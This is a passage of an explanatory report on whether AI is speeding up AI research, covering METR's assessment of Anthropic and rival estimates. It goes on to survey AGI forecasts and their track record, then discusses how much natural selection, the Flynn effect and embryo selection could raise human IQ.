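The equation includes only labour in research effort, but researchers also need computing power, or compute, to test their ideas. Epoch AI has estimated that OpenAI used most of its compute in 2024 for research and experiments, and only a minority for the final training of the models it released. If a million AI researchers had to share the same chips, waiting to run experiments would severely limit their progress.

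Karthik Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model that includes both inputs. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, devised it. Software progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

If the stock of chips is fixed, only the labour term grows as software improves. The 20-month case in the table can come from λ = 1 and β = 0.5. Fixing compute lowers the exponent on labour from 1 to 0.55, so λ − β is in effect only 0.05, and the doublings take nearly 15 years in total. In the 7.5-year case, where β = 0.9, fixing compute lowers the difference to −0.35. Each doubling then takes 27 per cent longer than the last, so there is no explosion.

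Researchers with a fixed stock of chips can still run more experiments as software improves, because each experiment takes less compute. If that applied to every experiment, the feedback would regain its full strength. It would not apply if researchers could learn what they need only from models as large as the newest ones, because those keep growing. In 2025 Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued that software gains alone might still produce an explosion, and that neither scarce compute nor the time a training run takes clearly rules it out.

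Greenblatt's formula also assumes that enough labour can make up for any shortage of chips, which may overstate how well labour can replace them. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tested this in 2025 with data on four AI developers from 2014 to 2024. Labour and compute replaced each other easily when they counted total research compute, but hardly at all when they measured compute against the size of the newest models. If the second result is right, extra researchers would soon achieve nothing without extra chips. The data were too limited to show which result is right.

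AI might also ease the shortage by running fewer wasteful experiments. If AI models chose experiments so well that a company learned twice as much from the same compute, software progress would be about 37 per cent faster under Greenblatt's formula.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most direct evidence that AI is already speeding up AI research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). From 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff reviewed Anthropic's internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, and held about fifteen interviews with employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment but received free use of Anthropic's models.

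METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The main measurement was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to Bot Mutiny, this pace amounts to roughly two years of past progress in one.

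Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. METR tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, though other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025. It saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

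Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the report, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers go faster. The missing evidence might not have settled the matter, since much of it had several plausible interpretations and Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to read it. Mowshowitz points out that the removed material included the analysis of possible bottlenecks, so readers have to trust METR on the point that matters most for the future.

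The public figures are less certain than the headline. Estimates of the acceleration range from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and it falls to 1.4 times when METR includes models from all developers. One explanation METR offers is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later climb. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. Chalmers's point about scales also applies here, because "twice as fast" describes progress only on this particular index. Even so, the result surprised well-informed people. Mowshowitz notes that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

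In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models the company had in mid-July were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the early warning threshold for automated research.

### Cotra's extrapolation

If AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more. Cotra (2026) calculates that speedup in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the removed evidence.

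Capabilities depend on both software and training compute. If training compute keeps growing at its previous rate, any acceleration has to come from software. If software used to supply half the growth, it would have to improve three times as fast to double the total growth rate. If it supplied two-thirds, it would have to improve two and a half times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty. She then assumes that labour and compute for experiments matter about equally to software progress, so the speed-up in labour has to be the square of the speed-up in software, or four to nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the help from AI has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. Cotra's final estimate is that labour has to speed up roughly ten times.

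She means that every researcher seems to live in a "time warp bubble", where ten days pass for each day outside. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve less, because they would have to coordinate. The tenfold figure is close to the twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic's staff reported informally.

Cotra expects the gains to compound, because better models further speed up the researchers who build the next ones. What she calls the naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. In the growth model, this corresponds to λ > β, a short first doubling and no shortage of chips. One year of acceleration can't establish that, because a single jump in pace followed by steady progress at the new rate would have produced much the same data so far.

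### How much of the speed-up comes from AI?

In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) at first largely accepted METR's findings, but he later changed his mind. He mainly objects that METR ruled out training compute as the explanation but not experimental compute. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips for experiments, so he thinks Anthropic's experimental compute has very probably grown faster than before. In Greenblatt's model, twice the usual experimental compute would by itself raise the overall pace by a factor of 1.24. In his later analysis, Tadepalli attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI.

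The more Anthropic's acceleration depends on extra chips, the less reason there is to expect it to compound within a year, because somebody has to manufacture and pay for chips, while software can improve as fast as researchers find ideas. This is true even if, as one could argue, the company buys the extra chips because AI has made its researchers more productive.

Tadepalli also doubts the staff reports. The twelvefold figure comes from informal polls on Slack, a workplace messaging service, in which employees answered with emoji. He works through the smaller figure of seven times. If AI made every researcher seven times faster, Anthropic would rather dismiss 98 per cent of its researchers, or lose 91 per cent of its experimental compute, than give up its best models. The 91 per cent figure follows from Greenblatt's formula, in which matching a sevenfold gain in labour takes about eleven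 times as much compute. Tadepalli suspects few of Anthropic's researchers would agree to either trade.

OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to work with the best current AI instead of the older GPT-5.2. The median answer was 30 per cent of their team's compute or 40 per cent of its headcount. Tadepalli calculates that this corresponds to a labour speed-up of only about 1.3 times, which would make overall progress 10 to 12 per cent faster. The comparison leaves out any help that GPT-5.2 already gave, and he expects the true effect to be a little larger.

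Part of the difficulty is that "speed-up" has several meanings. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt uses a strict definition, under which AI gives a company a fourfold speed-up if the company would be equally happy to lose all AI assistance and have its technical staff work four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking. He considered even a fourfold speed-up very unlikely at Anthropic. A person can honestly report that AI made a particular job ten times faster even if they spend most of their working week on other things.

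In METR's (2026) survey on AI use, the median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. METR had tentative reasons to think even these estimates were too high. It had also given little weight to an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff, criticising its sample size and the framing of its questions.

Counting code avoids relying on people's opinions, but it can overstate productivity gains. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Kwa (2026) argues that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, every standard economic model implies that coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's output. His colleagues at METR disagree, and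 AI-written code may well be wordier.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gives firmer evidence on the narrower question of how much a newer AI model speeds up a research task. Researchers randomly assigned participants to use Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours to speed up a program that fine-tunes AI models. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This was a pilot with one easily scored task. Because it compared two AI models, it cannot show how fast people would have worked without AI.

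Together, these results suggest that researchers are likely working faster, but it is doubtful that they are working ten times faster. If the speed-up is closer to two or three times, then either experimental compute explains much of what METR measured, or progress has accelerated by less than a factor of two.

Tadepalli thinks Google DeepMind's experience also counts against a large effect. Its own results on research automation look to him closer to OpenAI's than to METR's account of Anthropic. DeepMind has also caught up with its rivals in public models, which is hard to explain if better internal models give a company a decisive lead in research. He grants that it probably still trails them in internal models.

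### From AI research to everything else

Even if the feedback is strong and AI becomes better at AI research than any human team, it would have to surpass humans in nearly every other field as well to be superintelligent. Tadepalli argues that METR's report does not address this last step. He was responding to the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that had used METR's findings to predict superhuman AI research in 2027 and treats broader superiority as one more milestone in the same progression. People who expect superintelligence later often dispute that view because they think progress in other fields will have to wait for data that nobody can produce inside an AI company.

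This is a modern form of Chalmers's correlation obstacle, and he has a partial answer to it. Even if an ability doesn't automatically improve with skill in designing AI, better designers may be able to build systems that have it. A superhuman AI researcher that was a poor negotiator might still know how to train a good one.

But training needs some way to tell good work from bad. A computer can check a proof or time a program within minutes. It takes much longer to find out whether a medicine is safe over ten years or a business strategy pays off, and more intelligence can shorten the wait only where simulation or older data can substitute. Better designers might also find methods that learn far more from each example, as people do, which would make the shortage of data less serious. Tadepalli himself finds this kind of bottleneck plausible but says he has not studied it closely.

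METR's evidence is not enough to settle the question because it comes largely from tasks with clear answers. Lorica cautions that it may not apply to more complex work. If the bottleneck is real, AI research could accelerate enormously, yet machines could still be superhuman in software and mathematics for years before they surpassed people at most other things.

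## When do forecasters expect AGI and superintelligence, and how accurate have they been?

Forecasts of when machines will equal or surpass people at nearly all work range from 2027 to 2116. Forecasters disagree about how fast AI will improve, but much of the spread comes from how people worded the questions, when they asked them and how they combined the answers. The forecasts come from surveys of AI researchers, a standing panel that includes people with strong forecasting records, and models that extrapolate measured trends.

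### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) is the best-known round of a series that began in 2016. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, invited researchers who had published at six leading AI venues in 2022. Of the people its emails reached, 2,778 (15%) replied. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) called the survey the largest of its kind.

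The main question was about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents had to consider feasibility, not adoption, and assume that science would continue without major disruption. That assumption excludes some of what Chalmers calls defeaters. Their combined answers gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047.

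The survey asked other respondents about the "full automation of labor", the point when machines could carry out any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined answers gave a 50% chance of this by 2116.

These dates are hard to reconcile because occupations consist of tasks, so machines that did every task better and more cheaply could presumably do every occupation too. Full automation should then come no later than HLMI, but the survey's date for it is 69 years later. Both groups came from the same pool of researchers, so the wording is the most likely cause. Perhaps people think of something a program might do when they read "task" and of a surgeon's whole working life when they read "occupation". Many researchers evidently had no settled date in mind.

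The forecasts also depended on the form of the answer. Half the respondents named the years by which the chance of HLMI would reach 10%, 50% and 90%, while the other half gave the chance of HLMI within three fixed periods. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reports the raw answers. Among respondents who named years, the median for a 50% chance was 20 years away, or 2043. Among those who gave probabilities, the median chance was 30% within 20 years and reached 50% only for the 40-year period, which ends in 2063.

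To combine the answers, AI Impacts fitted a curve to each person's three answers and averaged the probabilities for each year. Averaging the years themselves would not work, because a few enormous answers pushed the mean year for a 10% chance of full automation to about 500,000 years from now. Adamczewski took medians and pooled the task and occupation questions, which gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. Adamczewski had little confidence that medians were better than means here, and advised against quoting a single year. A quarter of respondents put the chance of full automation by 2048 below 1%, and another quarter put it above 60%.

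Defensible choices can move the date from 2047 to 2073, so saying that AI researchers expect human-level machines in 2047 means rather little. Changes between survey rounds are more informative because the questions stayed nearly the same. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) reported that the HLMI date moved only from 2061 to 2059 between 2016 and 2022. The date then moved about 12 years closer in a single year, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT.

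The 2023 respondents did not expect superintelligence to follow HLMI quickly. Assuming HLMI eventually exists, the median respondent gave a 10% chance that machines vastly better than humans at all professions would exist within two years of it, and a 60% chance within thirty. AI Impacts also asked about a version of Good's feedback-loop argument, in which AI does nearly all research and technological progress becomes more than ten times faster in under five years. 29% of respondents thought the argument likely to be broadly correct, and 47% thought it unlikely.

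AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, whose full title ends "sooner than we thought", presents the next round. Researchers answered in December 2024, before GPT-5 and all the AI proofs of famous open problems, but the results came out only in September 2026.

Even a new survey of this kind would have weaknesses. People who build AI systems aren't necessarily good at predicting dates, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about their field.

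### The LEAP panel

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) conducts monthly surveys of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters, who have unusually good records at predicting world events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the results of the panel's eighth survey wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026.

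LEAP defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. Running it must cost no more than five times as much as employing a human worker.

The panellists estimated the chance that, before 2100, more than half of them would agree that such a system existed. They then forecast the year, assuming this would happen. The median expert put the chance at 80%. If it did happen, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

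People could easily misread these results as a 50% chance of AGI by 2050. But that date assumes that AGI will arrive this century, so each conditional figure has to be multiplied by 0.8 to give an overall chance:

- by 2039: 0.8 × 0.25 = 20%
- by 2050: 0.8 × 0.50 = 40%
- by 2065: 0.8 × 0.75 = 60%

If the chance rises evenly between 2050 and 2065, it passes 50% in about 2057. For superforecasters, the chance is about 40% by 2047. These figures are rough because the product of two medians may differ from the median panellist's estimate of the overall chance.

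LEAP's AGI is in most ways easier to achieve than HLMI, because it leaves out physical work, tolerates some failures and can cost more than a person. The panellists still did not give an earlier date than the researchers did in 2023, although they answered two and a half years later, after rapid progress. This may be partly because their forecasts had to allow time for a commercial product and a majority vote, and could take wars and bans into account.

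In a question closer to the Singularity itself, panellists rated AI's effect on society by 2040 on the forecaster Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale. The scale puts electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. On average, experts gave AI an 11% chance of reaching level 10 by 2040, and superforecasters gave it 8.5%.

Superforecasters had raised their average expected level for AI from 7.50 to 7.89 since the summer of 2025. Experts had raised theirs less, from 7.86 to 8.06.

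### The AI Futures Project's extrapolations

The AI Futures Project became known for *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a month-by-month scenario. Kokotajlo and colleagues considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI, but their median dates were somewhat later. Both can be true because 2027 can be more likely than any other single year but less likely than all the later years combined.

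In August 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, the group's most bullish member, gave a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. This means, roughly, AI good enough that a company would rather have only AI researchers than the best human team without AI. Less than three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that it would probably arrive in 2027. They also gave a 35–65% chance that, before 2028, AI would outperform top human experts at virtually all tasks and so be able to automate all white-collar work. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development much.

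The main cause was METR's assessment of Anthropic, which Lifland and colleagues took to mean that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Crediting AI with 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale gives a similar factor of 2^0.8 ≈ 1.74.

They then extended several trends to the point where AI researchers would be superhuman:

- **Research taste**, or skill at choosing worthwhile experiments. If it keeps improving at the recent pace, the date is July or September 2027, depending on how the calculation handles uncertainty.
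- **Labour speed-up**, as staff report it. Exponential growth gives mid-2028.
- **Automation at Anthropic.** The company has published the share of its research tasks at different levels of automation, and extending that trend gives late 2027.
- **Speed-up per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index.** Each point seems to be adding more to research speed than the last. If that continues, the date is July or December 2027, depending on how much AI was already helping a year earlier.

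Tom Davidson's simple model of the feedback loop also points to 2027, with superintelligence in about a year, but only if software improvements alone can sustain an explosion.

The group's own, more detailed model generates many possible futures from different assumptions. Lifland and colleagues kept only those in which AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7 by November 2026. In half of these, a superhuman AI researcher arrived by February 2027. The median date became later when they also required a speed-up of 1.2 times in May 2026, because this implied that the speed-up was growing more slowly than in most of the remaining futures.

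The dates agree fairly well, but the methods are not independent. Most rely on about a year of data about Anthropic and on METR's or the staff's judgment of how much AI was helping. If Tadepalli is right that extra computing for experiments explains much of the acceleration, that would weaken several of the methods at once.

The February date is especially fragile because keeping only the futures that match METR's measurement treats that measurement as certain. Even the most aggressive version of the model had given less than a 4% chance to such a large speed-up by November. The model may have been wrong, but the measurement may have been wrong too. If METR was five times as likely to report this result when the speed-up was real as when it was not, a prior chance of 4% would rise to only about 17%. Lifland and colleagues concluded that their model had been wrong, though they did not settle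 why.

| Forecast | When made | What it requires | Chance and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, tasks | October 2023 | Machines could do every task better and more cheaply than workers | 50% by 2047 |
| AI Impacts, occupations | October 2023 | Machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than workers | 50% by 2116 |
| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | Panel majority agrees that commercial AI outperforms strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work | About 40% by 2050 |
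| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI is better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |

Wording can explain the gap between the first two rows but not between the last two. The AI Futures Project describes a more capable system than LEAP does, yet expects it decades sooner. METR's assessment came out between the two forecasts and may have changed some LEAP panellists' forecasts too, but it is unlikely to have shifted most of them by twenty years. The gap mainly reflects disagreement about whether AI research will speed itself up and whether the gains will spread to other work.

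### Earlier dates for the Singularity

Good wrote in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine would more probably than not be built within the twentieth century, but none was. In 1993 Vinge said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. It did not arrive before 2005, and his window has four years left. Kurzweil predicted human-level AI by 2029 and the Singularity in 2045.

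Of these three predictions, only Good's has clearly failed. The other two remain open, although sceptics sometimes cite old predictions as proof that AGI is always a few decades away. Kurzweil's dates once looked extreme, but between 2016 and 2023 the researchers' median for HLMI moved from 2061 to within two years of his date for the Singularity. This shift doesn't show that his reasoning was right, because he and the researchers were predicting different things and both could still be wrong.

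More recent predictions have had mixed results. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks prominent public claims, and by September 2026 it had settled five of them. The only correct prediction was that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The failures included Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that radiology would end as a human job and Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The website chooses the "loudest" predictions, which are probably bolder than average. It also doesn't distinguish predictions that come true a few months late from those that never do.

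### Eighteen months of underestimates

Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI and a LEAP panellist, compared forecasts with measured progress in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) and reached a very different conclusion. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most over the previous 18 months. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic, and what they predicted for six months ahead tended to happen within six to eighteen months. Judged strictly by their dates, many of their predictions would therefore count as failures, even though they were closer to the truth than the superforecasters' were.

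Todd also checked his own forecasts. In August 2025 he expected AI to score 32% on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, but it reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He had been more bullish than most. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, he expected 23% by the end of 2026, but the best model had already reached 53% by the end of 2025.

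Forecasts could become outdated almost immediately. In the spring of 2026, LEAP's experts expected the 80% time horizon to rise from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and superforecasters expected 3.5 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR measured it at 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

Forecasters were most wrong about open problems in mathematics. In the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, the median estimate for when AI would solve one as hard as a Millennium Prize Problem was about 2054. An OpenAI model solved one of these, the Navier-Stokes problem, in September 2026, the month the survey's results came out. Todd had given a 7% chance of such a result by the end of 2027. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that in 2025 a quarter of LEAP's experts gave a chance of 81% or more that AI would solve a Millennium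 Prize Problem by 2040, and another quarter gave 30% or less. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few to predict the advance, and the AI critic Gary Marcus dismissed his forecast as "pure fantasy".

Todd blames his errors on two mistakes. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress of the previous year would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the faster trend continued. He also misjudged how benchmark scores rise. When a score is low, going from 2% to 4% is as large a step as going from 10% to 20%. A model that takes a year to go from 2% to 4% may therefore reach 16% two years later, whereas adding two points a year would give 8%.

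Todd's results are good evidence that forecasters were too cautious, but weaker evidence about who forecasts best. Better models raise scores in mathematics, programming and long tasks at once, so a dozen wrong forecasts may all come from underestimating how fast models would improve. People who expected fast progress will also look skilful after 18 months of it, even if they would have expected it in any period.

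While some forecasts were too low, most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected AI to have no large effect on economic output or employment by now.

### From benchmark forecasts to AGI dates

An AGI date depends on how fast AI is improving and how far it still has to go. Benchmark forecasts mainly test the first. If AGI required an 80% time horizon of 2,000 hours, about a working year, getting there from 3.1 hours would take a little over nine doublings. At one doubling every 3.6 months, METR's latest estimate for the 50% horizon, the 80% horizon would reach 2,000 hours in early 2029. At the older pace of one doubling every seven months, it would take until late 2031.

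If other kinds of work lag a thousandfold behind software, the ten extra doublings move the two dates to early 2032 and the second half of 2037.

All four dates fall well before 2050. Someone who accepts LEAP's median must expect the trend to slow a lot, or think that AGI requires something that time horizons don't measure. Neither view is unreasonable, given how the best models did on Epoch's office work.

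LEAP's results suggest only a loose connection between the two kinds of forecast. Superforecasters had underestimated recent progress more than experts, but in spring 2026 they gave a slightly earlier date for AGI. They also expected AI to reach an 80% time horizon of eight hours by 2028, while experts expected this by 2030. The superforecasters may have learned more from being wrong, since their view of AI's importance had also changed more.

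The recent record supports both sides. Todd expected AI to find new insights much harder than difficult problems with known answers, but in mathematics that gap closed much faster than he thought it would. Anyone who now expects a long delay between passing tests and doing real work could be making the same mistake. But AI's small effect on output and employment suggests that this delay has occurred in most of the economy. Mathematics may be a special case, because a computer can check a proof and nobody has to reorganise a company to use one.

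LEAP's dates are probably somewhat too late by the panel's own standards, because the panellists gave them before the summer's proofs and METR's report, and progress had already been faster than their short-term forecasts. The evidence doesn't show how much earlier the dates should be. The AI Futures Project's dates are probably too early, because they depend heavily on one disputed year at one company. They will be much easier to check than LEAP's. The group's central forecast will have failed if, at the end of 2027, no leading AI company would give up its human researchers and rely on AI alone.

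## How much more intelligent could evolution, embryo selection or gene editing make people?

People might also reach superhuman intelligence by changing themselves, and some proposals rely on genetics. Researchers usually express the possible gains in IQ points. The average IQ is 100 and the standard deviation (SD) is 15, so about two-thirds of people score between 85 and 115, and about one in 44 scores above 130.

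IQ tests measure intelligence crudely, but differences in scores are partly genetic. In *On the genetic architecture of intelligence and other quantitative traits*, the physicist Stephen Hsu (2014) reports that the IQs of identical twins raised apart correlate at 0.77, while those of unrelated children adopted into the same family correlate at 0.05. He concludes that genetic differences probably account for more than half of the variation in IQ among people who grow up in good conditions. Genetic differences can account for much less where poverty, malnutrition or lack of schooling is common.

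### Natural selection

Thousands of genetic variants affect intelligence, each very slightly. Hsu estimated from noisy data that there are about 10,000. In his simple model, one version of each variant lowers intelligence a little and has a frequency of 10%. An average person carries about 1,000 of these harmful versions, and someone three SDs above average carries about 900. To raise the whole population by one SD, or 15 points, selection would only have to reduce the frequency of each harmful version from 10% to about 9.7%.

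Even so, evolution is slow, because selection is usually weak and human generations are long. Breeders calculate the change in one generation as

R = h²S

Here S is how far the average parent exceeds the population average, counting each parent once per child, and h² is the share of the variation due to additive genetic effects. If parents averaged one IQ point above the population average and h² were 0.5, the next generation would gain half a point. At that rate, a gain of 15 points would take 30 generations, or roughly 800 years.

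This assumes that selection favours intelligence, but recently it may have worked against it. Researchers study selection with polygenic scores, which predict a trait by adding up the small effects of many genetic variants. *Human Capital Mediates Natural Selection in Contemporary Humans* reports that people whose scores are associated with less education and lower earnings have been having more children. The effect was concentrated among people with low incomes, little education or an early first child, and it reversed among mothers aged 22 and over. One possible reason is that high earners lose more income when they have children.

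According to *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia* (2026), variants that predict more schooling today became more common in the region over the long term, although in Iceland the trend reversed in the last century. Most of the people in the ancient record lived in societies without writing, so selection cannot have acted on schooling itself. Many of the same variants also lower the risk of traits related to type 2 diabetes, and selection may have favoured them for that reason.

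Results for recent generations also differ by sex and by country. *Natural selection on reproductive timing varies by education in twentieth-century Estonia* (2025) found that selection on education worked in opposite directions in men and women. *Problems with studying directional natural selection in humans* (2023) describes the evidence on education and income as conflicting. These findings don't suggest that unaided evolution will make people much more intelligent within the next thousand years.

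### Rising and falling test scores

Test scores have changed much faster than this. Average scores rose by about three IQ points a decade over the twentieth century, according to *The secular trend of intelligence test scores* (2021). This rise is called the Flynn effect after James Flynn, who documented it in the 1980s.

That is about 30 points in four generations. With h² at 0.5, selection could have produced this rise only if parents in every generation had averaged 15 points above the population, roughly as if the lower-scoring 60 per cent had no children. Nothing like that happened, so the causes must be mostly environmental. *Increasing IQ Test Scores and Decreasing g* (2024) lists better nutrition around birth, medical care and schooling as the explanations researchers cite most often. Hsu points out that American adults in 1900 had only about seven years of schooling on average, and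 that Europeans' height also rose by almost two SDs as living conditions improved.

More recently, scores have fallen in several countries. *Measurement-Invariant Fluid Anti-Flynn Effects in Population—Representative German Student Samples (2012–2022)* reports that German school students' scores on a test of reasoning with figures fell between 2012 and 2022. Ten years is less than half a generation, far too short for natural selection to have had a noticeable effect. Researchers still disagree about the cause.

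The Flynn effect also shows that a higher score doesn't always mean a proportionally more capable mind. By the standards of a century ago, an average person today would have an IQ of up to 130, yet nobody thinks most people are gifted. *To g or Not to g?* (2026) found that score gains on different parts of a test did not track how well each part measures general ability. Better conditions could still help many children, but they mostly help people reach abilities that others already have.

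### How embryo selection works

Parents who use in vitro fertilisation (IVF) often have several embryos to choose from. A clinic fertilises the eggs and lets the embryos grow for five to seven days. As *Screening embryos for polygenic disease risk* (2024) explains, an embryologist then removes a few cells from each embryo's outer layer, and a laboratory reads DNA from across the genome.

To make predictions from this DNA, researchers first need a genome-wide association study. They compare the genomes of hundreds of thousands of people and estimate how strongly each variant goes with the trait. An embryo's polygenic score is

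score = w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + w₃g₃ + …

where each g is the number of copies of a variant that the embryo carries (0, 1 or 2) and each w is the estimated effect of one copy. The clinic transfers the embryo with the highest score to the womb. Compared with picking an embryo at random,

expected gain ≈ i(n) × √R² × 15/√2 IQ points

i(n) is the expected maximum of n random draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and SD 1. It is 1.16 for five embryos and 1.54 for ten. R² is the share of the variance in IQ that the score predicts, so predicted IQs have an SD of 15 × √R² across the population. Siblings differ less than strangers because only half of the genetic variance lies within families, so the formula divides by √2.

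With five embryos and an R² of 0.05, the gain is 1.16 × 0.224 × 10.6, or about 2.8 points. With ten embryos and an R² of 0.10, it is 1.54 × 0.316 × 10.6, or about 5.2 points. The same calculation gives these gains for other cases:

| Embryos | R² = 0.05 | R² = 0.10 | R² = 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.8 | 3.9 | 8.7 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 5.2 | 11.5 |
| 100 | 5.9 | 8.4 | 18.8 |
| 1,000 | 7.7 | 10.9 | 24.3 |

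Selecting from a hundred times as many embryos only about doubles the gain, because each new embryo is less likely than the last to beat the best one so far.

### How large the gain could be

Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019), in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, tested this kind of formula on embryos they simulated by combining real people's genomes. Their score predicted 4.3% of the variation in IQ. Choosing the highest-scoring of five embryos gained about 2.5 IQ points, and choosing the highest-scoring of ten gained about 3.

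The philosophers Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom had given a much larger figure a few years earlier. *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016) describes their simulation of ten million couples, in which choosing the best of ten embryos gained 11.5 points. They assumed that genetic differences between siblings have an SD of 7.5 points and that a score could predict them perfectly. These assumptions are equivalent to an R² of 0.50 in the table, more than ten times the R² of Karavani and colleagues' score.

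The two papers therefore agree on the mathematics but differ on how good the score is. Shulman and Bostrom's conclusions were more cautious than the 11.5 points might suggest. They expected embryo selection alone to have significant but probably not drastic effects over the next 50 years, according to the abstract in *New Paper* (2013), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Shulman had been a research fellow.

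Scores will improve as studies grow, but not indefinitely. Karavani and colleagues projected that a study of ten million people could raise the gain from selecting among ten embryos to about 7 points. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, an online cost-benefit analysis, puts the ceiling for scores based on common variants at 9 points, while *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* puts it at about 6. Rare variants could add more, but researchers would need to sequence the whole genomes of very many people to measure their effects.

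### Why parents would usually gain less

Scores predict differences between siblings less well than differences between strangers. The Carmi Lab, one of the groups behind the 2019 study, explains in *Questions and answers on our paper* that part of a score's success comes from identifying people's ancestry, or from predicting what their parents are like and therefore what kind of home they grew up in. Embryos from the same couple share ancestry and parents, so this part of the prediction cannot help to choose between them. If it accounted for half of R², the gain of 2.8 points would fall to 2.0. For this reason, *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* argues that companies need to test their scores on pairs of siblings. Scores also work less well for people unlike those in the studies used to build them, as *Polygenic risk scores and embryonic screening* (2024) notes, and most of those studies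 have been of Europeans.

IVF reduces the gain further. The best embryo may not survive freezing or may fail to implant, and the parents then have to use the next best. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* modelled these losses with data from two groups of IVF patients. With the best score available in 2016, the gain fell from about 3 IQ points to between 0.4 and 0.7.

Parents may also care about other traits. If they give equal weight to four unrelated traits, the gain in each is half what it would be if they selected for that trait alone, according to Karavani and colleagues' formula.

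Even with a good average gain, the result for any one family would be uncertain. In an example from the same paper, average parents choose among ten embryos using a score that predicts 15% of the variation in IQ. The child's expected IQ is 106, but the 95% range runs from 88 to 125, and the child has about a one in four chance of being below average. The researchers could check the method directly only for height, which scores predict much better than IQ. In 28 large families with grown children, the child with the highest score was the tallest in only seven and was shorter than the average sibling in five.

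A gain of 3 to 5 points is also hard to notice. Hsu reports that scores from two sittings of a test typically correlate at 0.90 to 0.95, so the difference between one person's two scores has a standard deviation of about 5 to 7 points.

### Embryo screening on the market

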